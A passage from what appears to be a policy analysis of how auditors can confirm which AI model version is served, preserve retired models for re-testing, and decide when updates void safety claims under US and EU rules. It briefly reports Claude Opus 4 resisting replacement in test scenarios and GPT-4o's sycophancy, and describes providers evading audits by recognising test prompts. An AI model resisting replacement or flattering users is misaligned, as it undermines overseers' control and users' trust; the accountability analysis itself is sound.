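Repeated testing requires still more prompts. An auditor who ran this test every week for a year would have roughly a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Keeping that chance near 5% for the whole year requires a significance level of about 0.1% for each test, which takes about 2,500 prompts per version.

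The formula also assumes that the service behaves the same way throughout each round of testing. In the Gemini test, the 95% confidence interval around the first day's rate of 57% ran from 47% to 66%, but the rate twelve days later was 19%. A confidence interval from a single day doesn't account for variation between days, so an auditor who wants to make a claim about a version should spread the prompts over several days and measure how much the results vary.

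### When the provider recognises the test

A provider that can tell which requests come from an auditor can answer those with the genuine model and all others with a cheaper or less safe one. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could identify an auditor's requests by checking whether they match known benchmark questions or are similar to them in meaning.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose dividing the probes into a public set that anyone can use to repeat the check and a private set that the auditor keeps secret and replaces regularly. If the public probes show no change but the private ones do, the provider may have tuned its service to the public set. The requests also have to look like normal traffic, so the auditor must vary the accounts, internet addresses, locations and times of day.

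Once the auditor sends a private probe, the provider has it in its logs, so it is no longer private. Replacing the probes can make results hard to compare, because the new set may be harder than the old one. The auditor could draw both sets at random from one large secret pool, using different probes each time.

Secret prompts also make it hard for anyone else to check the auditor's result. The auditor could publish a salted hash of the prompts before the test and the prompts themselves afterwards. Readers could then confirm that the auditor hadn't picked the prompts to suit the result, and the used prompts could join the public set.

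Abraham and Bucknall expect rotation, or giving qualified outsiders access to secret probes, to reduce this kind of gaming but not eliminate it. Ristea and Mavroudis write that no set of probes can defeat a provider that has optimised against them. The tests are still useful for catching unannounced routine changes because they cost little and don't need the provider's cooperation.

### Permission to test

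An auditor may not be allowed to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall quote Cohere's ban on using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Five of the other eight developers have vaguer clauses that might also cover an audit. Hosts can add their own restrictions, such as Together AI's ban on "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Even a vague clause can put off a university's lawyers. Methods that make an audit hard to recognise add to the risk, because someone who sends thousands of harmful requests from several seemingly unrelated accounts looks much like the people the developer's misuse team is trying to block.

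The legal safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall propose for good-faith testing has parallels in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law. One of its conditions is that testers notify the provider. They should do so after the test, because a provider that knew about it in advance could change its behaviour while the test ran. Another condition, that testers have no commercial aim, could exclude firms that charge for audits, although these may be the only outsiders with enough staff to test a model every week. A rule against using the results to build a competing model would address the developers' concern more directly. The protection would also have to cover the use of several accounts and stop the provider from closing them.

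## Keeping retired versions for later re-testing

Even an auditor with permission to test can't repeat a published test if that version of the model no longer exists. Suppose a system card reported 962 refusals in 1,000 requests, and someone doubts the figure two years later. They can look for mistakes in the published method, but they need the original model to run the test again. Testing its successor wouldn't settle the question, because a low refusal rate could mean either that the old result was wrong or that the new model refuses less.

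The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 was in service for less than a week. The dated GPT-4o snapshots that OpenAI lists for retirement are from August and November 2024, so neither is that version. Researchers could measure its sycophancy now only if OpenAI has kept it and is willing to bring it back.

### What has to survive besides the weights

To repeat a published result, a tester needs the whole configuration and the test as well:

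- **Weights**, in the number format that users received. A hash published at launch can show that the stored copy is unaltered.
- **Tokenizer.** This file is small and easy to overlook, but with the wrong one the model receives the wrong input and may produce nonsense.
- **Inference code**, with the exact versions of its libraries and drivers and a note of the GPU type.
- **System prompt**, with the dates on which it was in use.
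- **Filters and routing rules**, along with any other models they use. Repeating a test of the Claude Fable 5.1 service would also require Claude Opus 4.8, which answers some flagged requests.
- **Inference settings**, and an interface that still accepts them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 returns an error if a request sets the temperature or either of two related sampling controls. Somebody repeating an old test at temperature zero has to use an earlier API version, and even those reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Google deprecated the same three controls in July 2026.
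- **Test prompts and grading instructions**, plus the grading model if there was one. OpenAI scheduled its Evals tools, which customers use to run tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026, along with its store of reusable prompts. Customers who kept a test only there had to move it.
- **Transcripts**, meaning every request and answer, with the random seeds.

If the model is gone, a sceptic can still regrade the old answers from transcripts, but can't ask new questions. If the model survives, a tester can also check whether it was restored correctly by running Token-DiFR, the token-by-token check by Karvonen and colleagues, on the old prompts and answers. Honest providers matched on more than 98% of tokens, so a much lower figure would suggest the wrong weights, the wrong settings or a faulty installation.

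The documents need preserving too, since developers edit their websites. Abraham and Bucknall had to use Internet Archive copies from up to a year earlier to see what some developers' documentation used to contain. Mistral makes it easy for outsiders to keep their own copy by offering the latest documentation for Mistral Large 3.0 as a single download, next to a table of release and retirement dates.

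### Stored, runnable and open to outsiders

A developer that promises to preserve a model may mean only that it will keep the files. Keeping the model runnable takes more work, because someone has to maintain the software, keep suitable hardware available and periodically check that the model still starts. Even then, outsiders can't query the model unless the developer also gives them access.

Outsiders can independently re-test a retired model only if they have access to it. Keeping the model runnable in-house or just storing it is still worthwhile, since the developer can repeat its own tests on a runnable model, and a court or regulator might order it to open a stored one. Deletion permanently rules out all of these options.

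### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists.

The stated reasons for keeping retired versions include research on past models, but not re-testing safety claims. Another reason is that some users value particular models even when newer ones are more capable. The most speculative reason is model welfare, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

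The remaining reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it took what Anthropic calls concerning misaligned actions. Anthropic hopes to reduce this behaviour by training models to respond better and by handling retirement in ways they find less troubling.

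Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to preserve the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment. It didn't commit to acting on any preferences a model expresses. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure, which Anthropic then developed.

The commitment is an incomplete basis for re-testing because it doesn't mention system prompts, filters, serving software or safety-test transcripts. It also may not cover every model behind a published result. Some of Opus 4.7's dangerous-capability scores came from unreleased snapshots, which Anthropic has promised to keep only if they were in significant internal use.

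The commitment doesn't include access to the models. Anthropic's deprecation documentation acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models in ongoing or comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. As of October 2026, the wording of the commitment itself had not changed.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. After retiring the model on 5 January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers find it compelling, and it intends to grant API requests liberally. Researchers can therefore still test Opus 3, but Anthropic isn't committing to keep other retired models available in the same way.

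In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi objects that a promise to keep the weights for the company's lifetime leaves them at risk if the company fails. He suggests that Anthropic also arrange for others to take over the weights in that case and hold them until they are safe to release. This seems sensible, because a failed developer is also the least likely to have staff who can answer questions about its old results.

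### Retirement at the other developers

OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish retirement dates, and OpenAI and Mistral also commit to minimum notice periods. The lifecycle documentation of all three lacks a comparable promise to keep the weights, though the companies may well keep them anyway.

| Developer | Minimum notice for main models | What happens to requests afterwards | Published promise to keep weights |
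|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail | Yes |
| OpenAI | 6 months | The standard API rejects them | None in its deprecation policy |
| Google | No fixed period in its deprecation notices | They fail or go to a newer model | None in its deprecation notices |
| Mistral | 6 months | They fail | None in its lifecycle policy |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and its notice periods have exceptions for safety and compliance. The two GPT-4o snapshots get three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI doesn't explain why they don't get six. The snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` also shuts down on 14 January, so Facchini won't be able to repeat the yearly comparison through the standard API in September 2027. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 was due to shut down on 11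 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name.

OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. An auditor with a large budget could use this to re-test the model, but they would have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee the capacity.

Google's practice is the most awkward for anyone checking an old claim. A June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off", with its endpoint no longer available. But Google has kept several old names working by sending their requests to newer models. It released Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 18 November 2025, shut it down 111 days later and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks before Google began routing its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

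The same was due to happen to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, includes a notice that all requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` would go to `gemini-3.8-flash` from 1 December 2026. An auditor who used the old identifier after that date without reading the notice could easily conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro had changed, when they had tested a different model.

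Returning an error for a retired model is safer than redirecting the request to a newer one. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* specifies that requests to retired models return a 404 error, the standard "not found" response. Abraham and Bucknall report that the host Groq, like Google, redirects requests for older Llama identifiers to newer variants.

Anyone can keep a copy of the weights of Meta's open Llama models, so re-testing them later doesn't depend on Meta's retirement policy. It is unconfirmed whether Meta promises to keep its closed models, or whether xAI keeps retired versions of Grok.

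### Different hosts, different dates

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026. The model remained available on Amazon Bedrock until 10 September in most of the listed regions, 143 days later, which is the gap Abraham and Bucknall found. A later version of AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* adds regions with later dates. Access was due to end on 13 November in five of them, including Seoul, Mumbai and São Paulo, and on 27 November in central Canada, 221 days after Anthropic retired the model.

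| Model | Retirement at the developer | Retirement at another host |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Bedrock: 10 September to 27 November 2026, by region |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Bedrock: 14 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock: 8 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock: 8 April 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Azure: 14 October 2026 |

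Another host can retire a model before its developer does. In June 2026, Microsoft's listed retirement date for GPT-4.1 on Azure was three months earlier than the date OpenAI later set for its own API.

The later date could give an auditor a few more months, but the auditor might not get access. New customers can't use a model on Bedrock once AWS has classed it as "legacy", and Claude 3 Haiku entered that class in most regions on 10 March, before Anthropic had retired it. Existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model, so someone who tests once a month could lose it between tests. AWS also warns existing customers to expect higher prices in the last months. A new auditor probably had the best chance of access in a region where AWS didn't class the model as legacy until October.

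Google did something similar in September 2026, when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. New researchers couldn't test the models, even though Google was still serving them to others. Google's partners had tested one of these models, Flash-Lite, in the double-blind pilot. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks why one Google platform lists its retirement date as 20 October 2026 and another lists no date.

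A test of a retired version on another host can support or weaken the original claim, but it doesn't exactly repeat the original test because the filters and number format may differ.

### What storage and a week of testing cost

Cloud prices depend on the region and the length of the contract, so the calculation here assumes round figures of $0.02 per gigabyte per month for storage and $4 per hour for a GPU with 141 GB of memory. Storing one copy of a 2 TB model for a year then costs

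$$2{,}000 \times \$0.02 \times 12 = \$480$$

and three copies in different places cost $1,440.

To run the model, all the weights have to fit in GPU memory. Sixteen GPUs have 2,256 GB between them, which leaves about 250 GB for the model's working data. Renting them for a week costs

$$16 \times 168 \times \$4 \approx \$10{,}750$$

or about as much as storing one copy for 22 years. Keeping the same sixteen GPUs ready all year would cost about $560,000. Halving or doubling the GPU price wouldn't change the conclusion that storage is trivial for a large developer and that an occasional week of testing is cheap compared with a permanent service. A tester could fit a 4-bit copy on four GPUs, but it might refuse less often than the model in the system card.

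Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This is a good reason not to serve every old model to everyone, but a much weaker reason not to make one available for a week.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, but another expected that to cost nearly as much as running them permanently. Someone replied that most of the cost comes from answering millions of users, so running a model once a month would take negligible computing unless reinstalling its software proved difficult. That looks right for the hardware, because a week's rental costs about a fiftieth of a year's. Reinstalling the software could well cost more than the GPUs, since an engineer who spent a month on it would probably be paid more than $10,750.

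### Three ways to let testers in

The simplest arrangement is a research-only endpoint, an API address that the developer opens to approved testers. It could open for a fixed week each year so that several groups share the cost of restarting the model once. The closest existing example is Anthropic's practice of giving access to Opus 3 on request. The developer keeps the weights and can apply its usual checks against misuse. But it also chooses the testers, sees their questions and could substitute a different model, so this arrangement works best when nobody suspects the developer of cheating.

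Alternatively, the developer could deposit a copy with a third party, such as a national AI safety institute or an archive. This would preserve the model if the company failed or wanted to hide an embarrassing result. The deposit would have to include the serving software, filters and test records, because a third party with only the weights would struggle to reproduce the service. The third party wouldn't need to be able to read the files. The developer could encrypt them and split the key between, for example, the archive and a court, so that neither could open them alone. A contract would specify when the files could be opened, such as after a bankruptcy, a court order or an approved request to re-test.

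An enclave opened on request would keep the weights and the questions secret, and its signed report could include a hash of the old weights for the tester to compare with the one from launch. Unlike the weights, the enclave's software has to be updated, because a careful verifier rejects old firmware with known flaws. Someone would have to rebuild the software for current machines each time and check it against the old transcripts. This is the most demanding of the three options, but it also suits a tester who doesn't trust the developer.

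An enclave can also run a deposited copy. The archive would hold the encrypted files, and the key holders would release the key only to an enclave whose report they had checked. The developer then couldn't block a test by refusing to cooperate.

### Theft, weak safeguards and old software

Any stored copy of a retired model could be stolen, and the model may still be dangerous. The developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the files and keeping them offline, which it can't do with weights that are in use. One offline copy therefore probably adds little to the risk the developer already runs while the model is in service. Depositing a copy with a third party adds more risk, because a second organisation has to protect the files and few archives are as secure as a frontier developer. For the most capable models, that may be a reason to give the third party only encrypted files and to run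 tests in an enclave.

Reopening an old model could also help people misuse it. Its refusal training may be weaker than its successor's, and attackers have had years to share ways around it. Adding today's filters would reduce the risk, but testers would then be measuring a new configuration. It would be better to limit access to vetted testers and leave the old safeguards unchanged. Anthropic evidently considered Opus 3, a model from March 2024, safe enough for every paying user, but that judgment doesn't apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted customers even while it is current.

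The objection about staff and software is harder to answer, because engineers leave, libraries stop working with new drivers, and data centres scrap old GPUs. The developer can save the whole software environment as a single image at launch, when everything works and the people who built it are still there. It can also start the model once a year and run a few hundred saved prompts, which would reveal a broken dependency while somebody still remembers how to fix it.

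At some point the original software won't run on any available machine, and an engineer will have to load the weights into newer software. This changes the configuration, and rounding differences alone will alter some answers. Testers can measure how much by comparing the new answers with the transcripts. If the original model refused 962 of 1,000 requests and the ported one refuses 960 of the same ones, a later tester can reasonably use it to examine the old claim. If it refuses 900, either the port is faulty or the old software contributed to the refusals in a way nobody recorded.

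## Deciding when an update ends an earlier safety claim

Fixed identifiers, hashes and attestation can all reveal that a configuration has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the published safety results apply to the new one. A hash changes just as completely when a developer fixes a typo in the system prompt as when it retrains the model. If every change ended every claim, a developer that patches its serving software each week would almost never have a valid system card. But a developer allowed to decide case by case and in private could keep quoting old results indefinitely.

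### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall observe that current rules rely on phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely tie them to measured behaviour. They propose three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty:

- **Capability trigger.** The update moves the model's score on a set of benchmarks by more than a threshold, significantly changes its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability it didn't have before. The developer then has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
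- **Drift trigger.** The model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated threshold. The shift might be in their meaning, or in how reliably they follow a required format. The developer has to update its documents.
- **Component trigger.** The developer changes the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing, tool access, the tokenizer or the amount of computation allowed per answer. It has to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

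The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the developer knows what it changed. The other two need measurements. Checking the capability trigger requires running at least a short set of tests on each update. The full evaluation, including any slow studies with human experts, follows only if those tests show a shift.

### A new filter, fewer bits and more training

Abraham and Bucknall present their thresholds as illustrations and leave the numbers open. Suppose a regulator requires developers to log a changed component within seven days and allows the refusal rate on 2,800 harmful requests to change by at most two percentage points. Suppose also that a model refused 96.2% of such requests at launch, and its developer is considering three updates.

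| Update | Component trigger | Drift trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter filter | Fires | Depends on the prompts | Fires, because refusals rise by 2.7 points |
| Weights rounded from 16 bits to 4 | Doesn't fire | Depends on the threshold | Borderline, because refusals fall by 2.1 points |
| Further training on users' ratings | Doesn't fire | Probably fires | Fires only if a test covers what changed |

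The new filter raises refusals to 98.9%, so the model is safer on this measure. The developer would still have to do a full re-evaluation, because the proposal requires one after any significant change in refusals, including an increase. That seems excessive, but ignoring all increases would also be a mistake, because a filter that blocks more questions about pathogens may also block a nurse's questions about infections. A short test with harmless requests would probably be enough.

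The filter also doesn't affect every claim. The developer can no longer quote 96.2% for the service, but results measured with the filters off still hold because the weights are the same. It only needs to repeat the tests that ran with the filter on, which it can identify only if it recorded the state of the safeguards beside each result.

With the rounded weights, refusals fall to 94.1%, just over the limit. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

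$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.962 \times 0.038 + 0.941 \times 0.059}{2800}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 3.2 points. A rule that says only "two points" doesn't settle this case. If the trigger fires whenever the measured fall exceeds two points, an update with a true fall of exactly two points will escape about half the time. The regulator could instead require the developer to show that the fall is smaller than two points. With this sample size, the measured fall would have to be below about 0.9 points, and a developer that wanted more room could pay for a larger test.

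The component trigger doesn't fire for the rounded weights, which looks like a gap in the proposal. Abraham and Bucknall class rounding as a change to the model itself, but the trigger's list covers the parts around the model. If refusals had fallen by 1.5 points and other behaviour had stayed within the drift threshold, the developer would not have had to notify anyone, even though it had replaced the whole weights file. The same is true of a small amount of further training. Adding "the weights, in any format" to the list would close the gap, and publishing a hash for each format would make the rule easy to enforce.

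The third update resembles the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. A set of harmful requests might well have shown no change, and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so the capability trigger could easily have failed to fire. The drift trigger would have been more likely to fire, provided its prompts included ordinary conversations about people's plans and worries. But under the proposal, drift only requires the developer to update its documents, so OpenAI would have had to report that the answers had changed without having to find out whether the change was harmful. The proposal would be better if large drift also required the developer to read a sample of the changed answers and test whatever looked wrong.

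### Who sets the thresholds, and how developers could get around them

Abraham and Bucknall write that thresholds depend on judgments about which behaviours matter, but they don't try to make those judgments. They expect developers to resist fixed numerical thresholds because these would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to change models quietly. Developers and regulators would probably negotiate the thresholds.

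A single limit on how much test scores may change would work poorly for all models, because the same change can be harmless to one safety claim and invalidate another. Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a biology test as dangerous. A five-point rise would push a model that scored 47% at launch past that threshold, but would leave one that scored 20% well below it. The developer could state in the system card how far each result may move before the conclusion drawn from it fails. An auditor could then check that margin before launch, when nobody yet knows which updates will rely on it.

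The developer should compare each update with the last version that went through the full evaluation, which has to remain available. If the developer compares each update only with the one before it, five updates that each lower refusals by 0.8 points would all stay within a two-point limit, but together they would take the invented model from 96.2% to 92.2%. Five is a plausible number, since OpenAI shipped that many major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

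Developers may also optimise for fixed reference tests while the model changes in ways those tests don't cover, as Abraham and Bucknall warn. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If one of two candidate updates would trigger a three-month evaluation, an engineering team will tend to choose the other. After enough such choices, the test results show little except that the team has been choosing updates that don't trigger an evaluation. Secret questions that change regularly would help, as in outside tests of a served model, provided that the tester puts each new set to both the old and updated versions.

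### Letting urgent fixes out first

A rule that required a full evaluation before any significant change would have delayed OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt and left the worse version in place for longer. It would also delay a filter against a newly discovered jailbreak that people are already using.

The component trigger allows for this, since the developer discloses the change within a set period and doesn't have to wait for permission. A fix large enough to set off the capability trigger as well is harder to handle. A sensible rule would let the developer ship it at once, provided it logs the change within a day or so and marks the affected safety results as unconfirmed. The developer would then have perhaps thirty days to repeat the tests before the old results lapsed.

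A developer could abuse an exception for urgent updates by calling every update urgent. The exception could be limited to changes that restrict the service, such as tightening a filter or removing a tool, and exclude newly trained weights. Restrictive changes would still need the later tests because they can also do harm. For instance, a filter against self-harm content might also block a crisis line's phone number.

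Restoring an earlier version is simpler. When OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, the old evaluation results applied again to the extent that the prompt, filters and other parts were the same as before. A developer that has kept the old version and recorded its configuration can therefore often make an emergency repair without new evaluation.

### California, New York and Illinois

Laws in three American states can require a new report after an update. All three use nearly the same words for the trigger and largely leave the developer to decide what those words mean.

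The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of one it already offers. A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that decision.

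The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Only the release date helps to identify a version. The list includes no snapshot identifier, hash or evidence about which model is answering users. A system card with the listed information counts as the report, so a card that names only a model family could apparently satisfy the law.

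SB 53 requires a report on a substantially modified model, but the report doesn't have to justify the modification. A large developer must publish a justification within 30 days when it makes a material change to its *framework*. Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. Ristea and Mavroudis, for example, say it requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system. The phrase they quote appears in the official summary at the head of the bill, but there it describes an older California law about training data.

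New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same trigger and list of contents as California's SB 53. One difference in wording may matter. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" determining when a model is substantially modified, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Because a precise threshold is easier to enforce than a vague one, these penalties give developers a reason to keep their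 thresholds vague.

Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day as New York's, MeriTalk SLG reports. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the trigger and the contents, but goes further by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". None of the three laws comes closer to addressing the problem of matching a claim to a model, but the summary still won't contain an identifier unless the developer chooses to include one.

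In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to report on substantially modified models has no separate starting date, so it seems to begin a year earlier. For 2027, Illinois apparently requires reports on substantial modifications without requiring developers to explain what they count as substantial. This gap may make little practical difference, because the same companies will need such an explanation for California anyway.

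From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

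Under the Act, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports. The Illinois governor's office calls this a safety audit, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or compare the served model with the tested one. Still, the auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe material deviations. If a developer's framework defined a substantial modification as a two-point fall in refusals, the auditor could ask for the year's test results and look for falls that led to no report.

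All three laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. Illinois also requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. None of these duties covers the model itself, so a developer could comply and still delete the weights that the documents describe.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation, transparency and monitoring after release for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice adds commitments on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall find that both often rely on "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a developer has to disclose an update or test again. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a numerical threshold for substantial modification, based on the computing power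 used, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. It doesn't cover a new system prompt, a weaker filter or a different routing rule, because these changes don't need training.

Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers to fit this framework. The capability trigger would lead to re-evaluation under Article 55 of the Act, which deals with models that pose systemic risk. The drift trigger would lead to an update under the Code's transparency provisions. Neither the Act nor the Code currently contains these triggers.

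| Rules | What leads to a new or updated report | Exact version | Hash or proof of the served model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A material or substantial change, mostly undefined | The documentation form's example gives only generation and size | Hash only "where available" |
| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Not listed | Not listed |
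| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Not listed | Not listed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Not listed | Not listed |

New York and Illinois could make their laws more useful without new legislation. Both require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office, and that office can decide what the statement must contain. The laws themselves mostly require addresses, owners and contacts. If the offices also required the identifiers and hashes of the models in service, each new version would presumably be a "material change" that obliges the developer to renew the statement. The offices might decide that they lack clear power to require this, and they would have to process many renewals.

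Developers could also face legal trouble for quoting old results. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company might break that rule if it weakened its filter but kept advertising its old refusal rate for nerve-agent questions. The prosecutor would have to show that the filter had changed, and a log of component changes would be the obvious evidence.

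### What a regulator loses when the version is unclear

After reports in late December 2025 that Grok had produced sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and state attorneys general demanded that xAI correct the problem. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that neither the version that produced the images nor the one xAI deployed to fix the problem is clearly identified.

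Without the first version, a regulator can't establish when the fault began. The images may have come from a model that had been in service for months or from a change made the week before, and the number of people affected could differ greatly between the two. The regulator also can't tell whether xAI's earlier safety tests were bad or out of date. The first finding would call for an order to test better, and the second for an order to test again after each update.

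Because the second version isn't identified, it is hard to know whether the remedy worked. Suppose an official tries a hundred of the reported prompts in January and Grok refuses them all. The official can't tell whether the company retrained the model or added a filter that recognises those prompts and few others. The change may also apply only in the official's country, or to the website but not the API. If the refusals stop in March, the official can't tell whether the company has undone its remedy or somebody has found a way around it.

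Regulators can demand internal records, so they may know more than the public. Ristea and Mavroudis don't claim that the uncertainty defeated any of the proceedings. But an order to produce records works best when it is specific, and records the company assembles after a scandal are weaker evidence than a dated public log. A component log would have given investigators a list of changes around the end of December, and hashes would have let them check whether the files xAI later handed over were the ones in use at the time.

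The new state laws would have done little to help. Their risk summaries concern catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither sexualised images of children nor sycophancy meets that definition. If a developer changed how its model handles either one, the laws would require at most a report with a new release date.

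### How long an audit stays valid

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues (2026) propose that an audit's conclusions should remain valid only while the assumptions behind them hold, which they call *live certification*. The alternative is a certificate that expires on a set date. Each live certificate states the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the model, and defines what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. A developer could therefore release an urgent fix without waiting for the review.

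They also recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine slow-moving things like a company's safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Configuration and API behaviour change fastest and would need continuous automated monitoring. An annual audit like the one in Illinois suits slow-moving things but is too infrequent for those that change quickly.

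Information security and aviation already have versions of live certification, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may change far more often than other regulated products, and sometimes gradually. There is also no agreement yet on what should lead to re-certification. Bucknall and Mavroudis are among the paper's many authors, so its agreement with *Silent Updates* and *Referential Security* on these points isn't independent support.

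Whether an auditor checks the served model at all depends on the depth of the audit. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical length | What it does about changes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Relies heavily on the company's word; conclusions have "a short half-life" | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Confirms that the tested and deployed models match | $1 million or more |
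| 3 | Several years | Monitors continuously; certificates degrade after material changes | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Adds hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million a year |

Re-auditing after every update isn't realistic, even though Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are loose. A model with five major updates in a year, as GPT-4o had, would need five level-1 audits, costing $1.5 million to $3 million in total. A level-2 audit could take longer than the version it examines stays in service, which was only eight weeks for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It would be cheaper to do one deep audit of how the company decides which updates need testing, and use automated checks to confirm that it follows that procedure.

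At level 2, auditors would compare models using statistical signatures of their behaviour, much as researchers already test APIs from the outside. That can catch a mismatch caused by carelessness, but Brundage and colleagues assume at this level that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they judged level 1 achievable, thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

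In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. It is unconfirmed whether those evaluators will check that the deployed models are the ones that were tested. With access to the serving machines, they could hash the weights in use, compare the result with the hash from the safety tests, and read the log of changes to prompts and filters, without exposing any of this to the public. They would need permission to inspect production systems as well as test copies, at times they choose, and the right to publish any mismatch.
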